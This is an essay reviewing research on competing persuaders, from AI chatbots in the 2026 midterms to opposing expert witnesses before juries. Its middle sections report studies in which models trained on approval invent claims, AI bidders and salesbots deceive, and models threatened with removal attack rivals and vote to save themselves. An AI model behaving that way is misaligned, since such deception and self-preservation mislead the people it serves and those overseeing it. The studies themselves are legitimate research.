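Suppose one company's assistant quietly argues for basic income, another's quietly argues against it, and half the public uses each. If each assistant moves its users 0.05 points on a five-point scale, the public's average view stays the same, but the two halves end up 0.1 points further apart. The assistants have polarized the public, but by so little that hardly anyone would notice.

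The two companies might not be evenly matched even if they used the same AI. In the experiment, the secret instructions for and against basic income mirrored each other, but participants whose assistant was told to favour the policy had an average of 3.0 conversations that mentioned it, against 1.8 for those whose assistant was told to oppose it. They also seem to have moved further (0.057 standard deviations against 0.022). In the open conversations, the advantage was reversed. People moved 0.42 standard deviations when the chatbot argued against basic income and 0.22 when it argued for it. These comparisons are only suggestive, because the researchers made them after seeing the data, but they are consistent with brief asides favouring the side that is easier to bring up and long arguments favouring the side with more to say to people who disagree.

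So secret persuasion by AI companies looks like a much smaller danger than the earlier experiments might suggest, whether or not the companies take opposite sides. There is more reason to worry about open persuasion, because a single open conversation worked well on the same kind of people. But someone has to start that conversation, and voters rarely do. In the last week of September 2026, about five weeks before the midterms, only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, according to an Anthropic analysis that the researchers cite.

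### What campaigns did in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns can text voters instead of waiting for them to bring up politics. A human usually writes and sends the first message, and a chatbot takes over if the voter replies, according to NPR. Marty Santalucia, a partner in one of the companies that sell this service, told NPR that 5% to 10% of people respond and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. At those rates, texting 1,000 voters would produce 5 to 20 long conversations.

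Chatbots from two rival campaigns would therefore seldom talk to the same person. Suppose both campaigns text the same 1,000 voters, each gets a reply from 10%, and replying to one doesn't affect the chance of replying to the other. Then 180 people talk to only one chatbot and 10 talk to both. The real overlap is probably larger, since some people reply to everyone, but campaigns could reduce it by texting only the voters they think they can win. If the chatbots are equally persuasive, their effects on the election result might still cancel out, but most people who reply would hear from only one side.

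CBS News reports that campaign chatbots record what voters care about and only "in some cases" try to change their minds. A campaign can use those records to choose its later messages, so the records may be more useful to it than the few votes a chatbot wins directly.

Candidates also tried to influence what general-purpose chatbots told voters about them. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes CampSight, a tool for tracking those answers. It comes from Run for Something, a liberal-leaning group that encourages people to seek office. One candidate for a transit board near Denver discovered that chatbots didn't recognise the election he was running in. To get the election listed on Ballotpedia, an election information site, he got profiles there for himself and his opponents, which also made it easier for voters to learn about his opponents.

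This kind of competition could expose more people to both sides than texting does, because a chatbot can use material from every campaign in a single answer. In Chong and Druckman's experiments, opposing messages cancelled out best when people received them together. But a campaign that supplies more of the chatbot's sources may get a better summary, and voters may not realise that a campaign wrote those sources. Jordan Haines, who led the work on CampSight, told Marketplace that candidates have "an immense amount of control" over the answers. He has an interest in the tool's success, and Marketplace cites no evidence that such efforts change votes.

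Campaigns used AI most visibly in advertising. They spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 elections (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). That is only about 1.5% of the record $12.06 billion that political advertisers spent over the cycle.

### A lopsided contest

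Deck reports that about 90% of the AI-generated ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. By September, the Wesleyan Media Project had found a similar imbalance, with sponsors on the Democratic side accounting for 11% of the AI ads it had identified and 14% of the spending on them. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports that Democratic operatives worried about privacy and about losing their jobs to AI, and that the party had mostly kept AI out of its ads.

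Advertising as a whole was much more even. In Senate races between September 28 and October 11, advertisers spent $267 million on behalf of Republicans and $196 million on behalf of Democrats, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 elections* (2026). The Republican share was 58%. Democrats also had many ads, but they made most of them without AI.

AI-generated ads may be no more persuasive than filmed ones. If so, the Republicans' lead in AI ads gave them no advantage beyond lower production costs, and campaigns still had to pay to run the ads. AI might matter more when it lets a campaign show something it couldn't have filmed, such as its opponent saying things he never said. An honest ad from the other side may not undo the damage from a fake ad, because viewers can't always tell which footage is real.

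Viewers often weren't told when an ad used AI. In May, 48% of the AI ads in the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* carried an AI disclaimer. By September, 31% did. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, cites an October report that more than 70% of AI campaign videos had no disclosure. Poor labelling also makes the party comparison less certain, because it would exaggerate the imbalance if Democrats used AI in subtler ways and didn't disclose it.

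Without figures for how many people talked to each side's chatbots, nobody can say whether they offset each other. Republicans seem to have adopted chatbots faster, but companies that sell texting chatbots told NPR that their clients didn't like to discuss them publicly. A survey cited by Marketplace found that 87% of campaigns and strategists used AI in their work, which could mean anything from drafting emails to persuading voters.

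### What people expect to dislike

Opposing chatbots could leave the vote unchanged and still reduce trust, but no study appears to have measured this in people who heard from both. The closest evidence comes from people who dealt with one persuader or only imagined doing so.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 Americans and 1,800 Britons to judge a campaign's hypothetical plan to contact people about an issue they cared about. The researchers randomly varied whether the plan used a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, and whether it aimed to inform people or persuade them.

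In both countries, people judged AI outreach to be less acceptable, less beneficial and more threatening to their freedom to make up their own minds. They also trusted the organisation behind it less and were more inclined to avoid campaigns in future. Outreach that aimed to persuade did worse on the same five measures than outreach that aimed to inform. The use of AI didn't clearly make people less willing to take part, so someone may disapprove of a campaign's chatbot and still reply to it.

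If both campaigns use chatbots, voters may trust both campaigns less. The size of this loss is uncertain because people often misjudge how they will react to something unfamiliar. In Costello and colleagues' experiments on conspiracy theories, people who actually talked to a persuasive AI came away trusting AI more, even when it had misled them. But these were not campaign chatbots, and people who trust AI more may not trust a campaign more for using it.

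The persuasion penalty also gives campaigns a reason to present persuasion as information. If both sides did so, voters would find it harder to tell when someone was trying to change their minds.

### Opposite accusations, one loss of trust

Politicians can also damage trust in AI by accusing it of favouring the other side. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, from February 2026, tested the effect of making such accusations before real conversations with ChatGPT. The 2,144 American participants each held a belief that most academic economists consider a misconception, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT tried to change their minds while sticking to the truth.

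Before the conversation, some Democrats read that ChatGPT's training data leaned right, and some Republicans read that it leaned left. The strongest version of this warning added true political facts about Sam Altman, who runs the company behind ChatGPT, and these were selected to make him look friendly to the other party. The version without those facts reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 23%, almost as much as the 28% reduction from the strongest version. A warning that AI can be biased, without saying in which direction, made no detectable difference.

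The strong warning also lowered people's general trust in AI chatbots by 0.10 standard deviations and their willingness to let AI challenge their opinions again by 0.20. These effects are small, but they come from a few paragraphs of text. The two parties' supporters read opposite accusations, which didn't cancel out across the sample because each group read only the one that would make it suspicious. Something similar could happen if Republican politicians call AI left-wing and Democratic politicians call it right-wing. Someone who heard both accusations might conclude that AI is fairly neutral, or that it is unreliable in general, but the experiment didn't test this.

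People who had read the strong warning wrote more and argued back more than the control group. That could have protected them from a dishonest chatbot, but this one was mostly telling them what economists believe. Only 22% of them abandoned their misconception entirely, compared with 34% of people who read no warning.

### Do people get tired of AI persuaders?

A persuader's effect can shrink over repeated rounds for reasons other than fatigue. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people changed their stance less often as a conversation with an AI went on, and rarely after about twenty turns. They may have been tired, or the AI may already have persuaded everyone it could.

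Conversations spread over several weeks would be a better test of fatigue. In *Talk2AI*, Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) had 770 Italians each hold four weekly conversations with the same AI model about climate change, anxiety over maths or health misinformation. After each conversation, participants rated how much it had changed their opinion, but the researchers published the dataset without reporting whether those ratings fell from week to week. The data may also be a poor guide to fatigue because only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered completed all four conversations, and anyone who got tired of the AI and left isn't in the final sample. The models were also instructed to point out fallacies in people's arguments, which isn't the same as arguing for an assigned side.

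The clearest evidence of a decline comes from *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025). People took a ten-question quiz, with two possible answers per question, while chatting with either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. On each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer they argued for.

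On the first question, people chose Claude's answer about 13 percentage points more often than a human persuader's. That lead shrank by about a point with each question, to roughly 4 points by the tenth. Human persuaders didn't lose influence. A second experiment with another AI model, DeepSeek v3, showed a similar decline.

Claude's influence fell by 1.6 points per question when it argued for the wrong answer, but by only 0.5 points when it argued for the right one, a decline small enough to be due to chance. If people had just tired of its long messages, the two declines should have been about equal. People also followed Claude less after an exchange in which they had stayed confident of the right answer while it argued for the wrong one. Liu and colleagues conclude that people learned to discount an unreliable persuader. Claude's repetitive style may have made this easier, since a separate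 analysis found more recurring rhetorical patterns in its messages than in the humans'.

This result is more hopeful than fatigue would be, because the quiz takers became harder to mislead without clearly becoming harder to inform. But they could recognize when Claude was misleading them only if they already knew the answer. A rival persuader might expose false claims that a listener would miss alone, or it might make true claims look false and lead her to discount both sides.

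## Simulations and models of rival AI persuaders

The quiz takers in Liu and colleagues' experiment learned to discount an unreliable persuader, but the persuader did not adapt to them. A campaign or company could train its AI on whatever wins people over, and its rivals could do the same. If false claims win people over, both sides' messages could become less truthful without either side gaining an advantage.

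El and Zou (2025) tested whether this kind of training makes AI less truthful. They use their paper's title, *Moloch's Bargain*, to mean winning a competition by sacrificing something more important.

### Training AI on an audience's approval

El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

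For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, read both, wrote down their thoughts and picked the product they would buy, the candidate they would vote for or the post they would like. El and Zou kept only the message that most of them preferred and trained the model to write more like it. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the simulated people's written thoughts.

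Each trained model then competed against its untrained counterpart on 1,024 new items per task, and GPT-4o checked the messages for problems. The table shows the results for the second version, which won slightly more approval on average.

| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | Problem | Share of messages with the problem, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% → 1.3% |
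| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Unsupported numbers | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Unsupported numbers | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Unsupported numbers | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Unsupported numbers | 7.8% → 5.5% |

One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. Another reported that a bombing had killed 80 people, when the article said at least 78. Populist language also rose from 27% to 30% of Qwen's campaign statements and from 23% to 25% of Llama's. But Llama's social media posts won more approval while containing fewer unsupported numbers, so winning approval didn't always require more falsehoods.

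The trade-off between sales and deception was less clear-cut than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the figures come from different versions of the training.

### How much the result depends on the simulation

That 14% rise amounts to about three more messages in 1,024. GPT-4o checked the messages three times, and in two of those checks Llama's rate of misrepresentation was exactly the same before and after training. The increase in Qwen's social media posts is much more convincing, because the count rose from about 17 messages to 49 and all three checks agreed closely.

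The check was crude because, for elections and social media, GPT-4o only looked for numbers or quantitative claims that weren't in the source. It would pass a lie that made no quantitative claim and count a true figure from elsewhere as disinformation. El and Zou compared GPT-4o's labels with their own on 20 messages for each type of problem and mostly agreed with it. But when only a few percent of messages have a problem, 20 are too few to show how many the check misses.

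The audience was also odd, with members including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. When El and Zou replaced these characters with profiles listing age, sex, education, income and whether the person lived in a city, training still raised win rates, usually by more than with the original audience. Misrepresentation and populist language still increased, by 18% and 19% on average. But unsupported numbers in campaign statements didn't increase on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

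Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, choosing them 56% of the time, but El and Zou didn't test whether people would notice the false claims. Real customers can look up a product or return it, which might make lying less profitable than it was in the simulation. The experiments are decent evidence that training on approval can make AI less truthful even when it is told to be honest, but much weaker evidence of how large the effect would be in a real market or election.

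### Do persuaders need a rival to become dishonest?

In El and Zou's training, the same model wrote both messages, so it was competing with itself. Wei, Desai and colleagues removed the competition in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026). They gave an AI prosecutor the evidence from real trials at London's Old Bailey and rewarded it only for making a simulated juror more confident of guilt. Against a stubborn juror, the number of claims it invented rose from about one per trial to more than six.

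So a reward for persuasion is enough to produce dishonesty, and competition matters mainly because it gives each side a reason to train for persuasion. Wei and colleagues also tried penalising deceptive and coercive tactics during training. The penalty cut the number of these tactics by more than half, but the smaller of their two models became only 27% more persuasive, compared with about 75% when they rewarded persuasion alone. A campaign that adopted the penalty could therefore fall behind a rival that didn't.

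A rival might also discourage a persuader from lying by exposing its lies. The AI prosecutor faced no defence lawyer, and the claims it invented late in training were easier for AI to recognise as false than its earlier ones. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), two AI bidders competed for a contract, and in some contests they could question each other's claims. Questioning did little to reduce falsehoods. Without any instruction to deceive, bidders said something false in 84–94% of contests when they couldn't question each other and in 80–92% when they could. The client, played by GPT-4o, had no way to check who was right.

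Ying and colleagues then let bidders read the record of a contest and rewrite their own instructions once. Their win rates rose from 2–10% to 20–48%, and the share of their turns containing a deception rose from 36–64% to 48–78%. Bidders told to learn honest strategies could win too, but some made more false claims per contest than the others, so they weren't a good test of whether honesty helps bidders win.

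Training opposing AIs together doesn't necessarily restore a balance between them. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found that AI bargainers trained to maximise their own payoffs became less honest. When both sides trained together, one came to dominate and the two were worse off overall.

### Why a ruler might want a divided public

Persuaders may also want different things from the public. In the experiments so far, each side wanted as much support as it could get. Kunievsky models a ruling group that needs only a majority and may want a different policy later. When persuasion is costly, such a group can prefer an evenly split public.

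Let p be the share of the public that supports policy 1 over policy 0. In each period, the ruling group learns which policy it now wants, and the chance that it wants policy 1 is π. It can then move support from p to a new level p′ at a cost c(p′ − p), which grows faster than the distance. The policy with majority support takes effect, and in a tie the ruling group chooses. Getting the policy it wants is worth H. If it currently wants policy s, the most it can expect from now on is

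V_s(p) = the maximum over p′ of { H · [it gets policy s] − c(p′ − p) + β · [π · V₁(p′) + (1 − π) · V₀(p′)] }

The square bracket after H equals 1 if the group gets its policy and 0 if it doesn't, and β is how much the group cares about the next period compared with this one.

Suppose H is 100 and moving opinion by d percentage points costs d²/4, so 10 points cost 25 and 20 points cost 100. Policy 1 has 60% support and the ruling group wants it. There is one more period, which matters just as much, and the group is equally likely to want either policy then. If it leaves opinion alone now, it has a one-in-two chance of paying 25 later to bring support down to 50%, an expected cost of 12.5. If it instead weakens its own majority now by lowering support to about 57%, it pays about 3 today and has a one-in-two chance of paying about 11 later, which reduces the expected total to about 8.

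Kunievsky proves that a single ruling group never moves opinion away from an even split, however long it expects to rule. Once opinion reaches 50%, the group keeps it there because it can then switch policies without paying for more persuasion. Opinion reaches that point faster when persuasion costs less.

### Why a rival can make the public less divided

Now suppose that group A rules first and group B second, and that B always wants the opposite of what A wants. An even split in support is no longer safe for A, because B can use it just as easily. But if A raises support for its policy to 70%, B would have to spend 100 to bring support back to 50%. Winning is worth only 100 to B, so B would gain nothing by doing this.

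The safe positions are ½ + Δ and ½ − Δ, where c(Δ) = H. Kunievsky calls them "semi-locks", because A benefits in the next period only if it still wants the same policy. If A currently wants policy 1, its main options are worth

- an even split: H − c(½ − p)
- a semi-lock: H − c(½ + Δ − p) + βπH

A can also leave opinion where it is. With the same numbers as before, the model gives these results at three prices of persuasion:

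| Cost of moving opinion d points | Support for A's policy at the start | Support after A's best move | What B does if it wants the other policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| d²/4 | 40% | 50% | Switches policy for free |
| d²/4 | 60% | 70% | Nothing |
| d²/16 | 60% | 60% | Lowers support to 50% and switches |
| d²/16 | 70% | 90% | Nothing |
| d²/40 | 70% | 70% | Lowers support to 50% and switches |

Cheaper persuasion can therefore increase or reduce polarization. At the original cost, a majority of 70% is already safe for A. At a quarter of that cost, A needs 90%. If A starts with 70% support, raising it to 90% is worthwhile, and the public becomes less divided. If A starts with 60%, reaching 90% costs too much, and B may later split the public evenly. At a tenth of the original cost, even unanimous support would not be safe, which is why cheap persuasion leads to an even split in Kunievsky's simulations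 of a long rivalry.

"Polarization" here means only how evenly the public is split, not how much the two camps dislike each other. A public at 90% isn't necessarily better informed, since A moved opinion there to make its own policy harder to reverse.

The model also lets only the group in power persuade in each period, so the two sides never answer each other as they would in a campaign. It assumes that opinion stays where the last ruler left it, but in the debaters' study, most of the effect of AI conversations had faded within a year. If large majorities faded that quickly, A would have to keep paying for persuasion to maintain them, and a semi-lock would be worth less.

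### Two persuaders in a network of AI agents

Persuaders also reach people indirectly, when someone repeats their arguments. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) simulated this with AI agents in five networks of 18 to 42 accounts, copied from real Twitter connections. One agent argued for a policy, such as a carbon tax, and in half the simulations a second argued against it. For ten rounds, the other agents read, replied to and shared posts, and the researchers measured each agent's agreement with the policy after every round. They ran 4,400 simulations covering 55 policies and four AI models.

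With one persuader, the audience's average opinion usually moved towards that persuader's side. With two opposing persuaders, the effects roughly cancelled, and average opinion ended much closer to the view the underlying model expressed when asked about the policy with no persuader present. That view often wasn't neutral, and if it was wrong, hearing both sides didn't correct it.

The researchers also reran a few simulations with the opening statement reversed but the same persuaders in the same positions. With two persuaders, opinion moved in the opposite direction on average. So the outcome depended more on what the persuaders were arguing about than on which agent argued for it or that agent's position in the network.

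Individual agents' views were less settled than the averages suggest. With GPT-4o and two persuaders, 58% of agents started out neutral and then swung back and forth, about three times the share with one persuader. The share that ended up opposed to the policy was 25.5%, compared with 4.5% with one persuader. Some of this difference comes from the design, because agents with one persuader started out anywhere from neutral to strongly in favour, while the starting views of agents with two centred on neutral and included some opposition. More of the agents with two persuaders could therefore count as neutral agents who swung. The study didn't compare its agents with people, who might not swing like this.

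### When the loser faces removal

Competition can also distract AI systems from the task. In *The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025), four leading models of the time worked on the same task, without assigned sides, and read one another's proposals over several rounds. In the competitive version, the models were also told that there could be only one winner and that the loser "will be removed from the platform". In some groups, a separate AI judge commented on the quality of each proposal after every round.

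| Task | Measure | Ordinary discussion | Winner takes all | Winner takes all, with a fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult search questions | Accuracy | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Open research questions | Factual accuracy of claims (0 to 1) | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Persuasive essays | Factual accuracy of claims (0 to 1) | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |

When threatened with removal, the models boasted about their own proposals, used alarmist language and attacked one another. This was much worse on the two open-ended tasks, which had no answer key. In the essay task, their proposals also drifted off topic in 81% of cases, compared with 15% in ordinary discussion.

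The fair judge reduced all of this and made the claims on open-ended tasks more accurate, though still less accurate than in ordinary discussion. But it halved accuracy on the search questions. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge's comments made the models converge too early and discouraged the speculative guesses that hard searches need. The scoring may also have contributed, since a response counted as correct if it contained the right answer, so naming several candidates raised the chance of being marked correct.

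When the judge favoured particular models regardless of quality, the models attacked each other less but flattered the judge much more. Having the models vote on the worst proposal reduced hostility about as much as a fair judge did, but as the rounds went on and models were eliminated, they increasingly used their votes to blame rivals and save themselves.

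## Opposing expert witnesses before a jury

Jurors have to sit through both sides' cases, whereas voters can ignore a campaign's texts. Jurors also hear the two sides close together, and neither side can speak only to the jurors who already agree with it. That removes two of the main reasons opposing messages may not cancel outside the laboratory. But a trial doesn't aim to make the two sides cancel, and the usual defence of having them argue against each other is that it brings out the facts.

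### How two biased parties can inform a jury

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined when this works. In their model, a party can hide facts from the decision-maker but can't invent any. Imagine a patient who sues a drug company because she believes its drug damaged her kidneys, and five facts that bear on the case:

| Fact | Who gains if the jury hears it |
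|---|---|
| A large trial found more kidney damage among people who took the drug | Patient |
| Her symptoms began three weeks after her first dose | Patient |
| A company scientist had warned of the risk in a memo | Patient |
| She has diabetes, which can also damage the kidneys | Company |
| A blood test before her first dose already showed poor kidney function | Company |

The patient reveals the first three facts and the company reveals the other two, so the jury hears all five, although nobody who spoke to it was impartial. If the patient's lawyer alone had spoken, the jury would have heard only the three facts that favor the patient.

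A sufficiently suspicious jury might not need to hear from the company. Jurors who know that doctors usually order a blood test before prescribing this drug could ask why the patient hasn't produced hers, and assume the result was bad for her case. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition may be unnecessary when the decision-maker is this sophisticated and knows what each party could have revealed. But people in experiments often read too little into silence. If the company produces the blood test, jurors don't have to infer the result.

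The argument depends on the facts being checkable, since otherwise the company could make up a blood test. Each fact must also be known to someone who gains from revealing it. If only the patient knows about the test, the company can't bring it up, which is one reason courts make parties hand over documents before a trial. Finally, the jury has to be able to take in all the facts. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) point out in *Competition in Persuasion* that their model assumes neither side can drown the other's information in useless messages. That assumption looks doubtful for an AI persuader that makes 37 checkable claims in one conversation, as the AI in the debaters' study did.

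### When a rival makes a party reveal less

Competition can also give both parties a reason to keep quiet. In an example from Gentzkow and Kamenica, two companies each sell a drug that works well for one patient in five, and each can publish tests that would tell every patient whether its own drug will work for her. Half of the patients buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy only if the better drug is more likely than not to work. The companies' shares of all patients are then:

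| | Company 2 stays silent | Company 2 publishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Company 1 stays silent** | 25% each | 40% for company 1, 20% for company 2 |
| **Company 1 publishes** | 20% for company 1, 40% for company 2 | 34% each |

Whatever company 2 does, company 1 sells more by staying silent, because if it publishes, four patients in five learn that its drug won't work for them. The same is true for company 2, so neither publishes and the patients learn nothing. If the companies colluded, they would both publish.

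The result changes if each company can test the other's drug, because each has a reason to publish its rival's failures. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that people get no less information when the parties compete than when they collude, as long as each party could produce as much information alone as all of them could together. A trial comes fairly close to meeting this condition when both sides' experts can examine the same evidence. The parties in a trial also have more directly opposed interests than two companies that both want more customers. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2020) finds that when one persuader's gain is the other's loss, they reveal the whole truth in most cases.

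*Competition in Persuasion* (2021), a laboratory experiment that shares its title with Gentzkow and Kamenica's paper, had one player try to get a listener to guess red. In some games, a second player tried to get her to guess blue. The theory predicted that a rival would make the first player reveal everything. Players revealed more when they had a rival, and the listener earned more, but the players still held some information back.

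In these models, presenting evidence is also free. In practice, a company has to pay lawyers to sort through its documents and may have to reveal trade secrets. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) shows that because of such costs, adding a second party can do harm even when it opposes the first.

Suppose the drug company has test results that would leave the jury 60% sure the drug is safe, while silence would leave it at 50%. Presenting them is worth the cost only if it gains at least 10 points, so a company with no opponent would present them. Now suppose the patient also hires an expert. Because its own results are favorable, the company expects her expert to have little evidence against the drug, and it expects the jury to notice. It therefore expects the jury to move from 50% to 54%, on average, even if it stays silent. Presenting the results would then gain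 only 6 points, so the company withholds them. The jury now sees the patient's evidence but not the company's, and Kartik and colleagues find that this can leave it less informed than if the patient had no expert.

If hiding evidence costs money, the effect reverses, and each party reveals more when it has a rival. Kartik and colleagues cite the $70 million fine that American regulators imposed on Honda in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. In their model, an extra party is unambiguously useful when there are penalties like this.

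### Do rival advocates search harder?

In the *adversarial* system of the United States and Britain, the parties do most of the work of finding facts, while in the *inquisitorial* system of much of continental Europe, the judge takes an active part.

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives a reason to prefer two partisans to one neutral investigator. The argument assumes that nobody can observe how hard an investigator is trying, so the court can pay her only according to its decision, with a bonus if her evidence changes the outcome. Once she finds evidence for the patient, she stops looking, because equally good evidence for the company would offset it and she would lose her bonus. Two advocates don't have this problem, because each is paid for finding evidence for one side. Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise the result as showing that two advocates either produce more information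 or cost less than one investigator.

Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, had already tested whether partisans search harder for facts. They asked 104 first-year law students to play lawyers in the case of a man who stabbed his friend with a piece of glass after the friend knocked him down. They told half the students to win the case for a client and the other half to help the judge reach a fair decision. The students bought facts with points they believed would affect their pay, then chose which to pass on to the judge.

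When only a quarter of the facts favoured their side, the partisan lawyers bought about 26 facts, compared with 20 for the neutral lawyers. When the facts were balanced or favourable, there was no reliable difference in how many facts the two groups bought.

Two partisans didn't give the judge more facts either, but they did give a different mix. If the facts the lawyers found were split 25–75, two neutral lawyers passed on the same split, while two partisans passed on roughly 36–64. Lind and colleagues saw some merit in this, because lawyers may by chance find an unrepresentative set of facts, and extra searching by the weaker side corrects for that. But if the evidence as a whole favours one side three to one, two partisans make the case look closer than it is.

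In 2000, Block and colleagues compared the two systems in an experiment where one party deserved to lose and a hidden fact would have shown it. When only that party knew the fact, it came out more often under the inquisitorial procedure, and decisions were more accurate. When the other party had a clue about the fact, the adversarial procedure did better. As with the patient's blood test, a rival helps if it knows roughly what to ask for.

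Block and Parker's later analysis of some of the same data found that, when the decisive fact stayed hidden, adversarial decision-makers were less accurate than inquisitorial ones and more inclined to divide the disputed money equally. One of the two advocates in this experiment was in the wrong, so an equal split was a mistake, though it is a natural response when opposing advocates seem to cancel out.

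Partisan searching also costs money. Gordon Tullock, whose contest model opened the discussion of wasted spending, criticized adversarial trials. In a more recent laboratory experiment that simulated a lawsuit, parties spent more and defendants who had taken proper care won less often when the outcome depended mainly on the parties' own efforts than when the judge's findings carried more weight.

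None of this settles whether the adversarial or the inquisitorial system is better. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) presents a model in which neither is better in general. In the adversarial system, the parties know more than a neutral investigator does, but the court sees only the most favourable evidence from each.

### Opposing experts and junk science

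The assumption that jurors can take everything in is harder to defend for expert testimony. A juror who understands a blood test taken before the first dose may still not know whether a study of 10,000 patients was properly designed. In *Daubert*, a 1993 case about scientific evidence, the US Supreme Court suggested that an opposing expert would help protect jurors from junk science. The psychologist Margaret Kovera has spent much of her career testing that idea. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, she asks whether opposing experts, cross-examination or a judge's instructions would make jurors' decisions better reflect the quality of the evidence.

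An opposing expert could make jurors better at telling good research from bad, which is *discernment*. Or she could make them trust all experts less, which is *blanket doubt*. These invented ratings show how similar the two can look:

| | Trust in an expert with sound research (0–100) | Trust in an expert with flawed research (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| No opposing expert | 70 | 70 |
| Opposing expert, discernment | 70 | 40 |
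| Opposing expert, blanket doubt | 50 | 50 |

A researcher who tested only cases where the first expert relied on flawed research would see trust fall in both cases and might conclude that the opposing expert had worked. To tell the two cases apart, she also has to test whether trust falls when the first expert is right.

Levett and Kovera tested the effect of opposing experts in an experiment published in 2008. People from the community read a transcript of a criminal trial in which the defence called an expert. The researchers varied the quality of that expert's methods. They also varied whether the prosecution called no expert, one who gave ordinary opposing testimony, or one who specifically addressed the defence expert's methods.

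Jurors gave more guilty verdicts whenever the prosecution had an expert, whether the defence's research was good or bad and whether or not the prosecution's expert addressed its methods. If jurors had been telling good research from bad, her testimony should have hurt the defence more when the research was flawed, especially if she explained the flaws. Instead, they had become sceptical of both experts.

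But doubting both sides equally helps whichever side would win if no expert had testified, and that side can create the doubt by hiring an expert. Here it hurt the defendant, who lost the benefit of his expert even when the research was sound. In the kidney case it would probably hurt the patient, because she has to prove her claim while the company only has to keep the jury unsure.

Levett (2005) followed up this work in a dissertation, *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*, with three more studies that used different materials, including a sexual harassment trial and a murder trial. An ordinary opposing expert again made people doubt all the expert testimony. Levett also tried several ways of improving the safeguard and concluded that they might have potential but needed more research. The finding would be more convincing if unconnected researchers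 had repeated it, and reading a transcript is very different from watching two witnesses argue for days.

Jurors may treat the experts' disagreement as evidence. USLAW's *Not So Expert Testimony*, an article for lawyers, reports that when two similarly qualified experts flatly contradict each other, jurors conclude that the field has no consensus and then trust the science less. The petition against climate science in van der Linden and colleagues' experiment may have worked the same way. The jury sees one expert on each side, however many scientists agree with each, so a lone dissenter can seem to represent half the profession.

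In a more encouraging experiment, 155 mock jurors judged a sexual assault case that included invalid testimony about hair found at the scene. Those who then heard a defence expert explain the limits of hair comparison were more likely to acquit, while instructions from the judge made no difference to verdicts. But all the jurors heard invalid testimony, so the result doesn't show whether the defence expert helped them recognise bad evidence or made them doubt all such evidence, good or bad.

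### What helps listeners choose the right expert

Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth?*, had 324 students solve maths problems from a college entrance test, each with two possible answers. Before each problem, two students chosen as experts saw the correct answer and told the others which one to pick. One expert earned 50 cents for every listener who got it right, and the other earned 50 cents for every listener who got it wrong. The listeners knew how the experts were paid but didn't know which expert was which.

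In some versions, the researchers fined experts for lying, or checked their statements and replaced any false ones. In others, the experts exchanged reasons for up to three rounds, and the listeners read the transcript.

| Rules for the two experts | Change in experts' chance of telling the truth, compared with rivalry alone (percentage points) | Change in listeners' chance of a correct answer, compared with working alone (percentage points) |
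|---|---|---|
| Rivalry alone | n/a | +14 |
| 50% chance of a check | +5 | +23 |
| 50% chance of a check, $1 fine if caught lying | +41 | +46 |
| $1 fine for every lie | +41 | +51 |
| $15 fine for every lie | +44 | +56 |
| Exchange of reasons, free of charge | −11 | +44 |

The gain from rivalry alone is uncertain, and it came from cases in which both experts gave the same true answer. Listeners sensibly trusted opposing experts who agreed, and the two agreed on a false answer only twice. When the experts disagreed, rivalry alone gave listeners little basis for deciding which one to believe.

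A $1 fine was almost as effective as a $15 one, even though a successful liar could earn $5.50. Courts also punish perjury, but a fine for lying is less effective against an expert who tells no lies and cites only the studies that suit her client.

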